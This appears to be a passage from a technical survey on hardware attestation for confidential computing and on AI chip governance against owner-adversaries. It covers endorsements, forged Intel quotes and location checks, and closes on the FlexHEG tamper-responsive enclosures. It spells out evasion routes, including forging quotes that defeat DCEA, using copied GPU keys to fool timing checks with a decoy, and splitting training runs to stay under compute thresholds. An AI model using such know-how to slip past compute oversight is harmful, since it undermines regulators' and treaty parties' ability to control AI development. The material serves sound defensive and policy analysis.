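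To avoid endorsing the wrong machine, a cloud company would record the permanent number of each processor it buys. When a server generates a PIID, Intel signs a statement listing the processors in that server, and the company endorses the PIID only if those processors are in its inventory. Firmware updates don't change the PIID, but a factory reset generates a new one, so if the company resets a server before selling it, the old endorsement no longer matches any machine.

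A server that is removed without a reset keeps its PIID. The endorsement format has no way to revoke an individual endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, so the endorsement of a server stolen after one year could remain valid for another four. The owner could revoke the signing certificate, but this would also invalidate every other endorsement signed with it. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods and separate signing certificates for separate groups of machines.

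An endorsement also identifies a machine's owner, not its location. A verifier who knows that a large cloud company owns a server will reasonably assume that it is in a guarded building, but the company has not signed a statement saying so. By July 2026, Intel had published open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements, but only for its own TEEs.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, extends the idea to AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's planned confidential virtual machines, and any organisation can use it. An administrator first checks the chipmaker's signature on the certificate or report that contains the chip's identifier. The organisation then publishes the identifier in its own certificate, which has the same format as website certificates. A verifier performs the normal attestation check, validates the organisation's certificate and compares the two identifiers.

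Sakurai assumes an attacker who has a server they can open, has stolen its attestation key and can read all the published certificates, but can't touch the organisation's own machines. If the attacker presents a forged quote with one of the organisation's certificates, the identifiers in the two differ. On AMD servers, TEE Anchor can read the identifier from the attestation report. An attacker with a stolen AMD attestation key could write any identifier there, so the verifier must also compare it with the one in AMD's certificate for the key.

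In tests with at least 200 runs each, the additional check took 5.2 milliseconds for a TDX quote, 36% more than the normal check alone. For an SGX quote that Microsoft's remote service verified, it took 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5% more. Creating a certificate took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. Sakurai tested the Arm version only on emulated hardware because no production chips were available.

Unlike POE, TEE Anchor lets an organisation revoke a single machine's certificate. The organisation has to revoke the certificate when it sells the machine, because Sakurai leaves resettable identifiers to future work.

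### Linking the quote to a cloud's TPM

An endorsement of the hardware doesn't reveal which hypervisor the server runs. A compromised insider could install a modified hypervisor on a properly endorsed server and use it to spy on confidential virtual machines through side channels. Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to check both the hypervisor and the machine's origin. Its stronger version is for customers who rent a whole physical server:

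1. The server starts with an Intel feature that records hashes of the hypervisor and other host software in the server's physical TPM. The cloud company has certified this TPM.
2. The host runs a virtual TPM for the confidential virtual machine. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the recorded hashes match an approved configuration, and the physical TPM signs a statement about this key.
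3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its TDX quote.
4. The verifier sends a random number and receives a TDX quote and a TPM quote. It checks the signatures, the random number and the hash of the key, and compares the boot measurements that appear in both quotes.

Two servers with the same software produce the same measurements, so a verifier needs the cloud company's certificate for the TPM to identify the server.

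Rezabek and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and network traffic but has no physical access to the cloud company's servers. Their main concern is that the confidential virtual machine runs on the attacker's own server, which forwards the TPM requests to a server in the cloud. DCEA is meant to expose this because the TDX quote contains the hash of the local TPM's key, while the cloud server's TPM signs with a different key. They also formally prove that an accepted pair of quotes comes from a single machine.

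The proof assumes that nobody can forge a hardware signature, but TEE.fail showed that Intel quotes can be forged. An attacker who has extracted a PCK from their own server could rent a cloud server, run the expected software on it and request a genuine TPM quote. They could then forge a TDX quote with the same measurements, the same random number and the hash of the rented TPM's key. All the checks in step 4 would pass. DCEA relies on the TDX quote to connect the processor to the TPM, so it has the same flaw as BuilderNet's Azure check. To catch the forgery, the verifier would also have to look up the processor's identifier in a list, or the cloud company would have to certify which processor belongs with which TPM.

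DCEA is also slower than checking an endorsement. In 500 runs on Google's cloud, a quote from a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, TDX attestation 0.05 seconds and the comparison of measurements 0.2 seconds. Rezabek and colleagues put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. On physical servers, the TPM quote took 0.55 seconds and TDX attestation 1.1, which would bring the total to nearly 1.9 seconds if the steps ran one after another. These delays are acceptable once per connection. Limited availability is a greater obstacle. Of the five cloud companies the researchers compared, only Google fully supported both versions of DCEA, and AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurements that DCEA compares.

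### Witnesses who inspect the machine

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies that mostly work with TEEs or blockchains, is building a shared registry for cases in which the operator can't or won't sign an endorsement. The registry links the identifiers of processors to the places where they stand. Its specification has three levels:

- At Level 1, people confirm that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control.
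- Level 2 adds cryptographic evidence from DCEA.
- Level 3 adds continuous monitoring.

Only Level 1 was operating when *Physical integrity* described the project in 2026. At this level, a verifier knows that witnesses once linked the processor to a provider. A forged quote from an unregistered server fails, as it would with any processor list. But the witnesses must check each processor individually, which limits how far the registry can grow, and they would not notice if someone moved the server the next day.

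The alliance spreads trust over several organisations so that one dishonest member can't register a machine alone. *Proof of Cloud*, by alliance member iExec, states that a group of members must all approve an entry, whereas Sakurai describes a majority vote, which could register a machine even if some members objected.

### What a key stolen in the garage can still forge

The table assumes that the attacker has stolen a PCK from their own server, which no custodian has approved.

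| Remedy | Who signs or publishes it | What the verifier learns | Does the forgery pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor list, including Google's | Cloud company or network | The processor is on the list | No |
| Azure's virtual TPM | Microsoft | The TPM is in Azure | Yes, if only the quote links TPM and processor |
| AWS Nitro | Amazon | The software runs at AWS | No, as no Intel key is involved |
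| POE | Owner, or another signer for the owner | The owner's name | No |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The organisation manages the machine | No |
| DCEA | Cloud company and Intel | The TPM and processor are in one cloud server | Yes, with a rented TPM |
| Proof of Cloud, Level 1 | Alliance members | Witnesses have confirmed the provider | No |

The remedies that resist the forgery work only against keys taken from unapproved servers. If someone extracted a server's key before the server reached the data centre, or bribed a technician to extract it there, the forged quotes would contain an approved identifier. Sakurai suggests resetting a server's platform information on arrival to make any key extracted earlier useless.

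### How the networks changed their admission rules

The WireTap researchers advised networks to require permission beyond a valid quote before letting strangers join as trusted nodes. According to *Physical integrity*, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had such controls or added them.

The WireTap researchers used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain network for confidential contracts, and received its master key. Secret now admits machines on Azure automatically because it accepts Microsoft's signature as an endorsement. Other machines must be on an approved list or win a vote by the network. On the day TEE.fail came out, Secret Labs told its users that neither data nor funds were at risk and that node operators did not need to act. Admission rules can keep out new attackers with forged quotes, but they don't stop an operator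 who has already been admitted from reading the memory bus of their own node.

Phala, the company behind the dstack toolkit, responded that users could check whether their software runs only on approved processors in verified data centres. It also promised that users could detect and revoke relocated hardware "immediately". Level 1 of Proof of Cloud does not provide this, because its witnesses do not monitor a machine after checking it.

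BuilderNet already restricted who could take part and which network addresses they could use. Marlin's Oyster network still lets new operators join without approval, but only on AWS Nitro, so it relies on Amazon instead of choosing its operators.

Automata supplies a program that checks Intel quotes on blockchains, and many other projects rely on it. The TEE.fail researchers forged a quote that passed the program's check on a test network. Some projects add their own restrictions, such as lists of approved addresses or financial penalties for misconduct, but those that admit anyone whose quote passes Automata's check are exposed to forged quotes. *Physical integrity* proposes that Automata also check endorsements. For POE, this would mean verifying the owner's signature and comparing the PIID in the endorsement with the one that accompanies the quote.

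TEEs had attracted blockchain networks largely because strangers could take part without anyone's permission, and these changes undo much of that. An endorsement system could still accept many custodians, including small hosting companies in different countries, but someone would have to decide whose signatures count.

### If the custodian is dishonest

These remedies all assume that the custodian is honest or at least accountable for what happens to the machine. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is plausible for a large company that has many customers and holds one hospital's data, but less convincing for a small host that holds the keys to a blockchain network worth many times the host's annual revenue.

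A dishonest custodian can truthfully sign that it owns a server, then attach an interposer to the memory. Flashbots also describes a data centre that secretly hands endorsed servers to an outside attacker without resetting them, so their endorsements remain valid. DCEA's checks of the hypervisor would not reveal either attack, because neither requires a change to the approved host software.

Customers can hold a custodian accountable only if they can find out what it did. *Physical integrity* gives the example of national security letters, which are US government demands for records that can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. It is unclear whether any order could force a company to attack its own TEEs, but if a secret order did, the company's reputation would not suffer and the customer would have no reason to leave.

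Using several custodians protects the integrity of a result better than it protects a secret. If ten custodians run the same computation, a single honest one can reveal that the others have altered the result, but if all ten hold the same secret, any of them can expose it. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. The chance that all ten are dishonest, and could agree on a false result, is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. The chance that all ten keep the secret is only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

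In multi-party computation, a network splits a secret into shares and several custodians compute on them jointly, so that none of them holds the whole secret. An attacker then has to compromise several custodians. The computation is slower, especially when the machines are far apart, because they have to exchange data throughout.

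## When the chip's owner is the adversary

Endorsements and shared secrets help customers who can find an honest custodian. Export controls on AI chips and treaty limits on training runs must also work when the custodian is the suspect and the evidence would come from the suspect's own chips.

An owner-adversary is someone who possesses a chip, controls all the software around it, and benefits if its reports are false. They may hold the chip legally, as in a licensed data centre, or illegally, as a smuggler does.

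### The owner compared with a cloud insider

The table compares this attacker with a dishonest employee of a cloud company.

| | Cloud insider | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the chip | Minutes or hours between checks | The chip's whole working life |
| Chips to ruin in trials | Few, because colleagues notice losses | As many as the owner will pay for |
| Laboratory access | Has to bring equipment into the building | Can take the chip to a laboratory |
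| Secrecy | Has to avoid cameras, logs and colleagues | Has nobody on site to hide from |
| Legal risk | Dismissal and prosecution | Penalties under export or treaty rules, if the enforcer can reach the owner |
| Motive | One customer's secrets | Continued use of the chips |
| State backing | Unusual | Possible, and the owner may be a state |

How many chips an owner could afford to ruin depends on their price. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, which works out to at most $37,500 a chip. An owner of 1,000 such chips who ruined 20 while practising an attack would lose up to $750,000, or 2% of the stock. Since each GPU has its own key, the loss is worthwhile only if the owner learns a method that leaves the other 980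 working.

An owner who keeps a chip for five years can also use any attack that researchers publish in that time, and can refuse the firmware update that would stop it.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), mentions several motives chip owners might have, including hiding smuggled chips, preventing a regulator from shutting chips down remotely, and avoiding taxes or scrutiny.

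Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts adversaries into three tiers by their resources:

- **Tier 1** consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack the logic of a system, for example by altering poorly protected firmware or exploiting a mistake in a licence check.
- **Tier 2** consists of well-resourced groups, other than states, in countries that tolerate them. With commercially available equipment, they can try to read a key from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage during a check, but only on selected chips.
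- **Tier 3** consists of states with specialised semiconductor laboratories, which can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits.

Ansari considers laboratory attacks too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips, even for a state. Ansari sees a more serious danger in a state inserting a back door during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

The bus attacks weaken the boundary between the lower tiers, because an interposer that costs less than 1,000 dollars puts a physical attack on a server processor within reach of an ordinary company. No comparably cheap attack on a data-centre GPU's attestation key is publicly known, so the boundary may still hold for GPUs.

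### Location, licences and workload reports

Much of the current debate builds on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposes using AI chips to help enforce rules about their own use. A hardened security module on each data-centre chip would check that the firmware was valid and up to date, and block the chip if it was not. RAND also published a study of hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2024. These proposals would have a chip do up to three things while in its owner's possession.

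To prove its location, the chip signs a challenge from a server at a known place, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

An operating licence is a digital permission that a manufacturer or regulator renews periodically. Without a current licence, the chip slows down or stops. According to Ansari, RAND's version would reduce an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells access to features already in its processors.

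In a workload report, the chip supports a claim about how it was used, such as how many operations a training run performed or which dataset it used. CNAS proposes using a TEE for these reports so that the owner does not have to reveal the data or the model. RAND suggested adapting the counters that Nvidia's H100 already has for operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest approach but also the weakest, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

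The owner has to defeat a different part of the chip in each case.

| Function | What the chip does | What the owner has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of location | Signs a challenge promptly | The secrecy of the signing key |
| Operating licence | Checks a regulator's signature | The check, or the logic that slows the chip |
| Workload report | Records its work and signs the result | The signing key, the counters or the software that uses them |

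An owner can often evade a licence without stealing a key. The chip can check the regulator's signature with a public key, which cannot be used to forge licences, so the owner would instead try to make the chip ignore the result of the check.

A talk at a hacker conference in September 2026 gave an example of owners removing a manufacturer's limits. Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, reported unlocking the CMP 170HX, a version of Nvidia's A100 GPU that Nvidia had restricted to cryptocurrency mining. Usable memory rose from 8 or 10 GB to 64 GB, and the card regained its full computing performance of 200 trillion operations a second. Nvidia had imposed both limits in firmware rather than by permanently disabling the circuits.

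The case is only partly comparable to an operating licence. The card predates Nvidia's confidential computing mode, its restrictions separated two commercial products, and the researchers did not extract an attestation key. But the case shows that people will work to remove a chip's restrictions long after its sale if doing so could give them a much better chip, and a licensed AI chip would offer a similar reward.

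### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. These ratings bear most directly on an owner-adversary:

| Mechanism | Rating |
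|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Location from reply times, in software | Near-term |
| Location built into hardware with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
| Attestation and licensing based on commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| The same, secure against a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation on AI chips | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
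| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative, with no prototype |

The ratings measure whether someone could build a mechanism, not whether it would withstand the chip's owner. Ansari rates software location checks as near-term partly because a cheater "would need to relay signals at light speed". That is true only if the key stays in the chip.

CNAS acknowledged in 2024 that commercial versions of these technologies typically do not resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to provide adequate hardware security. Ansari adds four years for enough of the new chips to enter use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

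Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, has urged caution about several of these ideas. According to Ansari, Heim and colleagues judged that regulators could not yet verify workloads in detail without seeing the customer's code or data. In a broader study, Heim and his co-authors called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". Heim has also warned, with Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench existing power. Better tamper resistance would not answer that last objection, because it would also make the controls harder to escape if a government abused them.

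### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some form of location check on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

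The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable" and cover techniques that are feasible when the Act takes effect.

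The mechanism need not be cryptographic. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations (presumably formal statements by staff, not reports signed by a chip), or signals from the chips. Rehman notes that the Commerce Department would choose among these options, so it could implement the Act without relying on any chip's attestation key.

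The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that members of Congress moved in July to put it and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, and that China objected. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

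The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The US government still allows case-by-case sales to China of the H200, which is one generation older. A ban makes diversion more profitable, which gives owners of legally exported Blackwell chips more reason to defeat location checks.

### Nvidia's location software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said, though never in writing, that they could implement the measures. Newsroom America reports that this goes further than anything Nvidia has said publicly and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

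Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the necessary timing data. Neither Nvidia's statement nor Foster's account makes clear whether Nvidia's software would sign its replies with the GPU's attestation key.

Supporters of the bill assume that location checks would use such a key. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group campaigning for the bill, says the checks would build on the remote attestation that modern GPUs already offer. In *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, GeoComply, which sells location checks, describes the chip's private key as "unextractable", a property that an owner-adversary would test. If Nvidia's software instead sent unsigned replies, it would offer less protection, because an owner could answer from any computer without stealing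 a key.

### What a ten-millisecond reply shows

Satellite positioning works badly for this purpose because, as Transformer explains, the signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to imitate. IAPS considers checks based on delay the most promising alternative. They use landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time $t$ between sending and receiving. If signals travel at speed $v$, the distance $d$ to whatever signed the reply satisfies

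$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 km. The answering device is therefore within half that distance, or about 1,000 km.

Suppose an exporter sells 1,000 GPUs to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, with a landmark in the same city. A reply within 10 milliseconds would place a GPU within 1,500 km of the landmark, even if the owner used radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,800 km away and the mainland is further, so such a reply rules out both.

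The method gives only the chip's maximum distance from the landmark. Cables rarely run straight, and routers and signing add time, so the chip is usually much closer than that maximum. A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. The landmark can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, because congestion can only make the chip seem further away.

If the owner moves the GPUs to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, and leaves an ordinary computer in the original building to forward the challenges, each challenge has to travel to Shenzhen and back. That takes at least 25 milliseconds over fibre, so the check fails. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that owners can easily route location signals through other networks. This objection holds for checks that rely on an internet address, but forwarding only lengthens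 the delay in a timed and signed exchange.

The timing check would also have exposed a borrowed GPU report like the one in the TEE.fail experiment, if the other GPU was far enough away.

A copied key defeats the check. If the owner extracts the 1,000 keys before moving the GPUs, the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the challenges itself and reply within a millisecond or two. Every signature is valid, and the fast reply correctly shows that a device with the right key is near the landmark. But that device is a decoy, and its reply contains no information about the GPUs in Shenzhen. More landmarks would only locate the decoy more precisely.

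One computer could sign responses for all 1,000 GPUs, since a signature takes very little computation. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, identifies this weakness and proposes recognising a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key.

### From the owner's access to the limits of attestation

The case against relying on today's attestation to govern chips has two premises and a conclusion:

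1. A regulator can trust a chip's report only if the owner can't copy the signing key or alter the parts of the system that produce the result.
2. The makers of today's chips exclude an attacker with physical possession from their threat models.
3. A regulator therefore can't rely on today's attestation alone when the owner has a strong reason to cheat.

The copied key in Kuala Lumpur illustrates the first premise. Ansari supports the second by quoting RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". RAND also called for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary possesses them.

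A regulator who used these mechanisms would be relying on a property that the manufacturer does not promise. This does not mean the mechanisms are already broken. Vendors can exclude an attack from their guarantees even if nobody has managed to carry it out, and the keys in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs may prove hard to extract. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude from a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers that the mechanisms need robust protection against tampering, potentially by states.

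*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends timed location checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It expects the checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost, but also finds significant shortcomings that it says have received too little attention. Leads can be useful even if some are wrong, but a regulator who lifts export controls because of a chip's report needs that report to be right. O'Gara and colleagues note that governments might need extremely high confidence before lifting controls.

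### Keys in processors and keys in GPUs

WireTap, TEE.fail and the other bus attacks broke processors, but they would not defeat a location check that uses a signing key inside the GPU. That key does not cross the server's memory bus, so an interposer there would not reveal it. An owner would need a different attack to create the decoy in Kuala Lumpur.

Workload reports remain vulnerable despite this objection. They would rely on host software to connect the record of the GPU's work to a particular model or dataset, and an owner who has stolen the server's provisioning certification key (PCK) can forge the attestation quote that identifies this software.

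An attacker could also obtain GPU keys through methods unrelated to memory, such as the voltage glitching that defeated AMD's Secure Processor. That attack is a reason to test Nvidia's GPUs before making policy depend on them, though it does not show that glitching would work on them.

### Whether an attack pays at scale

Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be impossible to break if evading it costs Tier 1 and Tier 2 owners more than complying. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let $R$ be the cost of developing an attack, $c$ the cost of applying it to each chip, $g$ the owner's gain per chip and $n$ the number of chips. The attack pays if

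$$R + nc < ng, \qquad \text{or, when } g > c, \quad n > \frac{R}{g-c}$$

Suppose an attack costs 2 million dollars to develop and the owner gains 10,000 dollars from each diverted chip. If applying the attack costs 500 dollars a chip, it is profitable for anyone with at least 211 chips. If applying it costs 12,000 dollars a chip, it loses money however many chips the owner has.

The objection that attacks don't scale is therefore strong for methods that require a laboratory to open and probe each chip, but weak for methods that are cheap to repeat. Bus attacks on processors are cheap to repeat because an owner can move the same interposer from server to server, so the main expense for each one is labour. Exploiting a flaw through software would cost even less. Publication can also reduce $R$ for everyone else, as when the DDRop researchers released their designs and code.

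For GPU keys, both $R$ and $c$ are unknown. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security hardware of current AI chips, which would give regulators an estimate before they relied on that hardware.

### Support and repair

A smuggler may also depend on the manufacturer after the sale. Nvidia can refuse to repair a chip for an unauthorized owner, and a customer who asks for help risks revealing where the chip is. This puts pressure on a company that wants to run a large cluster for years.

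This pressure builds slowly, however. If 5% of the chips fail each year and the smuggler can't repair any of them, about 86% ($0.95^3$) still work after three years, so the smuggler has had most of the cluster's computing power for the whole period. An independent workshop could reduce the loss by replacing ordinary components.

Withholding firmware updates has little effect unless the chip stops working without them, as CNAS proposes for its security module. That requirement is a form of licence, so its effectiveness depends on whether the owner can disable the check.

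### A smuggler with 1,000 GPUs

At the prices in the Bloomberg case, 1,000 GPUs are worth up to $37.5 million. Suppose a smuggler buys them through a shell company in Malaysia and ships them to China. If the smuggler can't extract the keys, the chips will either fail the location check or stop responding to it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, then knows within days that 1,000 chips are missing.

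This would be a clear improvement, since the bureau currently has "no reliable way" to know where exported chips end up, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, quoted in AI Frontiers. But the alarm does not stop the chips from working, and by the time it is raised the shell company may have disappeared. CSET therefore recommends that a single body track where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner.

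Under an operating licence, chips that stopped checking in would slow down or stop working, so the smuggler would have to defeat the licence check on every chip. CNAS suggests sending early versions to exported chips as firmware updates, as an additional precaution for countries with a high risk of diversion. The mining card shows why a firmware limit should be treated only as an additional precaution.

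With copied keys, the smuggler could keep the location alarm from going off. An inspector in Kuala Lumpur would still discover the smuggling, because there would be one computer where there should be 1,000 GPUs. The location check is useful against smugglers today, but regulators should not assume that a chip is in place because a response was signed with its key.

### A licensed data centre abroad

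A licensed data centre has a known address, identifiable managers and a reason to comply, since it could lose access to future chips after a violation. It is more likely to misuse its GPUs on site than to smuggle them. For example, it might rent them to a prohibited customer or run a larger training job than its licence allows.

A location check can't detect who uses or controls a GPU. Tech Policy Press points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving a US company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. To distinguish these cases, the regulator would need workload reports, which the operator could falsify after using an interposer to extract one server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).

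A developer can sometimes evade a compute threshold without forging any reports. Ansari describes a RAND calculation in which a developer splits a training run of $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations into 58 parts of $10^{22}$ each. If the threshold lies between those two figures, the developer can truthfully report every part as below it. The regulator would have to link the reports to see that they came from one run.

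Inspections are practical here because the operator has agreed to the licence and the building can't move. Suppose the site should have 10,000 GPUs, but the operator has removed 1,000 and left decoys that respond in their place on the network. An inspector who picks 30 of the 10,000 at random and examines each one in person has about a 4% chance ($0.9^{30}$) of picking none of the missing GPUs.

That figure assumes a surprise visit. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that owners who know the date can rearrange the site beforehand.

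Attestation is most useful in this setting as a routine check between inspections. It catches mistakes and careless violations, and to defeat it an operator has to deliberately tamper with the hardware, risking the business if an inspector finds out. But an inspection that only counts GPUs would not reveal an interposer that the operator used for an hour and then removed.

### A state that has signed a treaty

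States may need hardware evidence for a treaty because inspecting AI models directly doesn't yet work well enough. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings can't reliably verify those workings to other parties, and calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify instead.

A state is also the most capable owner. It can order its companies to cooperate and keep the work secret, and it does not face prosecution at home. It may have spare chips and its own semiconductor laboratories. The other parties can withdraw from the treaty or impose sanctions, but only if they detect the violation.

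Ansari's argument about scale is weakest here, because a state does not have to defeat every chip. Suppose it declares a million GPUs and wants to hide a training run of $10^{25}$ operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If each GPU performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in training, then 10,000 GPUs need

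$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^4 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 29 days. The state has to falsify the reports of only 1% of its chips. At 1,000 dollars a chip, this would cost 10 million dollars. Even at 100,000 dollars a chip, it would cost a billion, which a large state could pay if it considered the result important enough.

The other parties would therefore need evidence that does not come from the chips, such as inspections, records of chip sales and measurements of electricity use. Ansari rates physical inspection and coarse power monitoring as deployable now, but power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. The mechanisms that could identify a workload, including on-chip counting, are among the least mature.

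A state that imports its chips may also suspect that the exporting country could use a licence to switch them off in a dispute, or could read more data from them than the treaty allows. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement for this reason, however well it works. Treaty hardware would have to resist tampering by the state that owns it while letting that state confirm that the manufacturer had not built in its own controls.

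## Designs meant to withstand the owner

Engineers who expect a chip's owner to attack it can make tampering difficult, make the chip destroy its secrets or stop working when someone tampers with it, make tampering visible to an inspector, or design the chip to hold no secret worth stealing. Most proposals combine several of these.

| Aim | Example | What the owner has to do to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
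| Resist tampering | Protective layers, many redundant checks | Get through every layer or disable enough checks |
| Respond to tampering | An enclosure that wipes the chip's keys | Get in without setting off the sensors, or block the response |
| Make tampering visible | Seals and inspections | Restore the seal, or keep the inspectors out |
| Need no stored secret | Licence checks that use a public key | Alter the circuit that does the check |

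### An enclosure that responds to tampering

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a proposal for AI chips that can prove how their owners used them and block work that breaks agreed rules. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" while keeping the chip usable, even for an owner capable of highly sophisticated physical tampering.

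*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the GPU, its memory and a small separate processor, which later reports call the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the GPU passes through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt or block it. A fine conductor runs through the enclosure's walls, and cutting or drilling into the enclosure changes the conductor's electrical properties. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and abnormal voltages. A battery keeps the sensors running while the chip is unplugged, and if the battery fails too, the enclosure treats this as tampering.

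According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the enclosure would respond to tampering by wiping all secrets, including the private key that signs the chip's reports. It could also blow many microscopic fuses to disable the GPU permanently. The sensors and the response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. This matters to a state that fears the exporting country could switch off its chips.

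The guarantee processor would observe the GPU's work directly, so a regulator would not have to rely on a quote from the host's processor to know what the GPU had run.

To count the operations in a training run, each guarantee processor would keep a log of every GPU that had contributed to its data. Suppose GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each GPU kept only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries for A and B, and only the highest value kept for each, the total is

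$$F = \sum_i \max(f_i) = 2{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 3{,}000$$

where $f_i$ stands for the reported counts for GPU $i$. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log for a million sources would take about 30 MB, which is little compared with the data GPUs exchange in training.

A developer could still split a large run into smaller ones by exporting a half-trained model and importing it again as new data. The guarantee processor would therefore accept large amounts of outside data only after an auditor had vouched for them or a long delay had passed. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching $10^{27}$ through ten consecutive runs would take more than two years.

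FlexHEG also addresses the concern that the manufacturer might build in its own controls. The guarantee processor's design would be open source, and inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Changing the processor's rules would require signatures from an agreed number of parties. Three processors from different makers could also run the same checks and vote on the result.

### How far the evidence for FlexHEG goes

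The best evidence that the enclosure can work comes from much smaller devices. IBM and Private Machines sell cryptographic processors in tamper-responsive enclosures with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for such hardware. In 2025, *Technical Options* reported four such products and no known public break of any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model.

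Adapting such an enclosure to a GPU is difficult because the heat has to get out. Petrie and colleagues calculated that conducting 700 watts from an H100-sized chip through two centimetres of copper would make the inner side about 42°C hotter than the outer. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Letting air or liquid through the wall would cool the chip better but would also give an attacker an opening.

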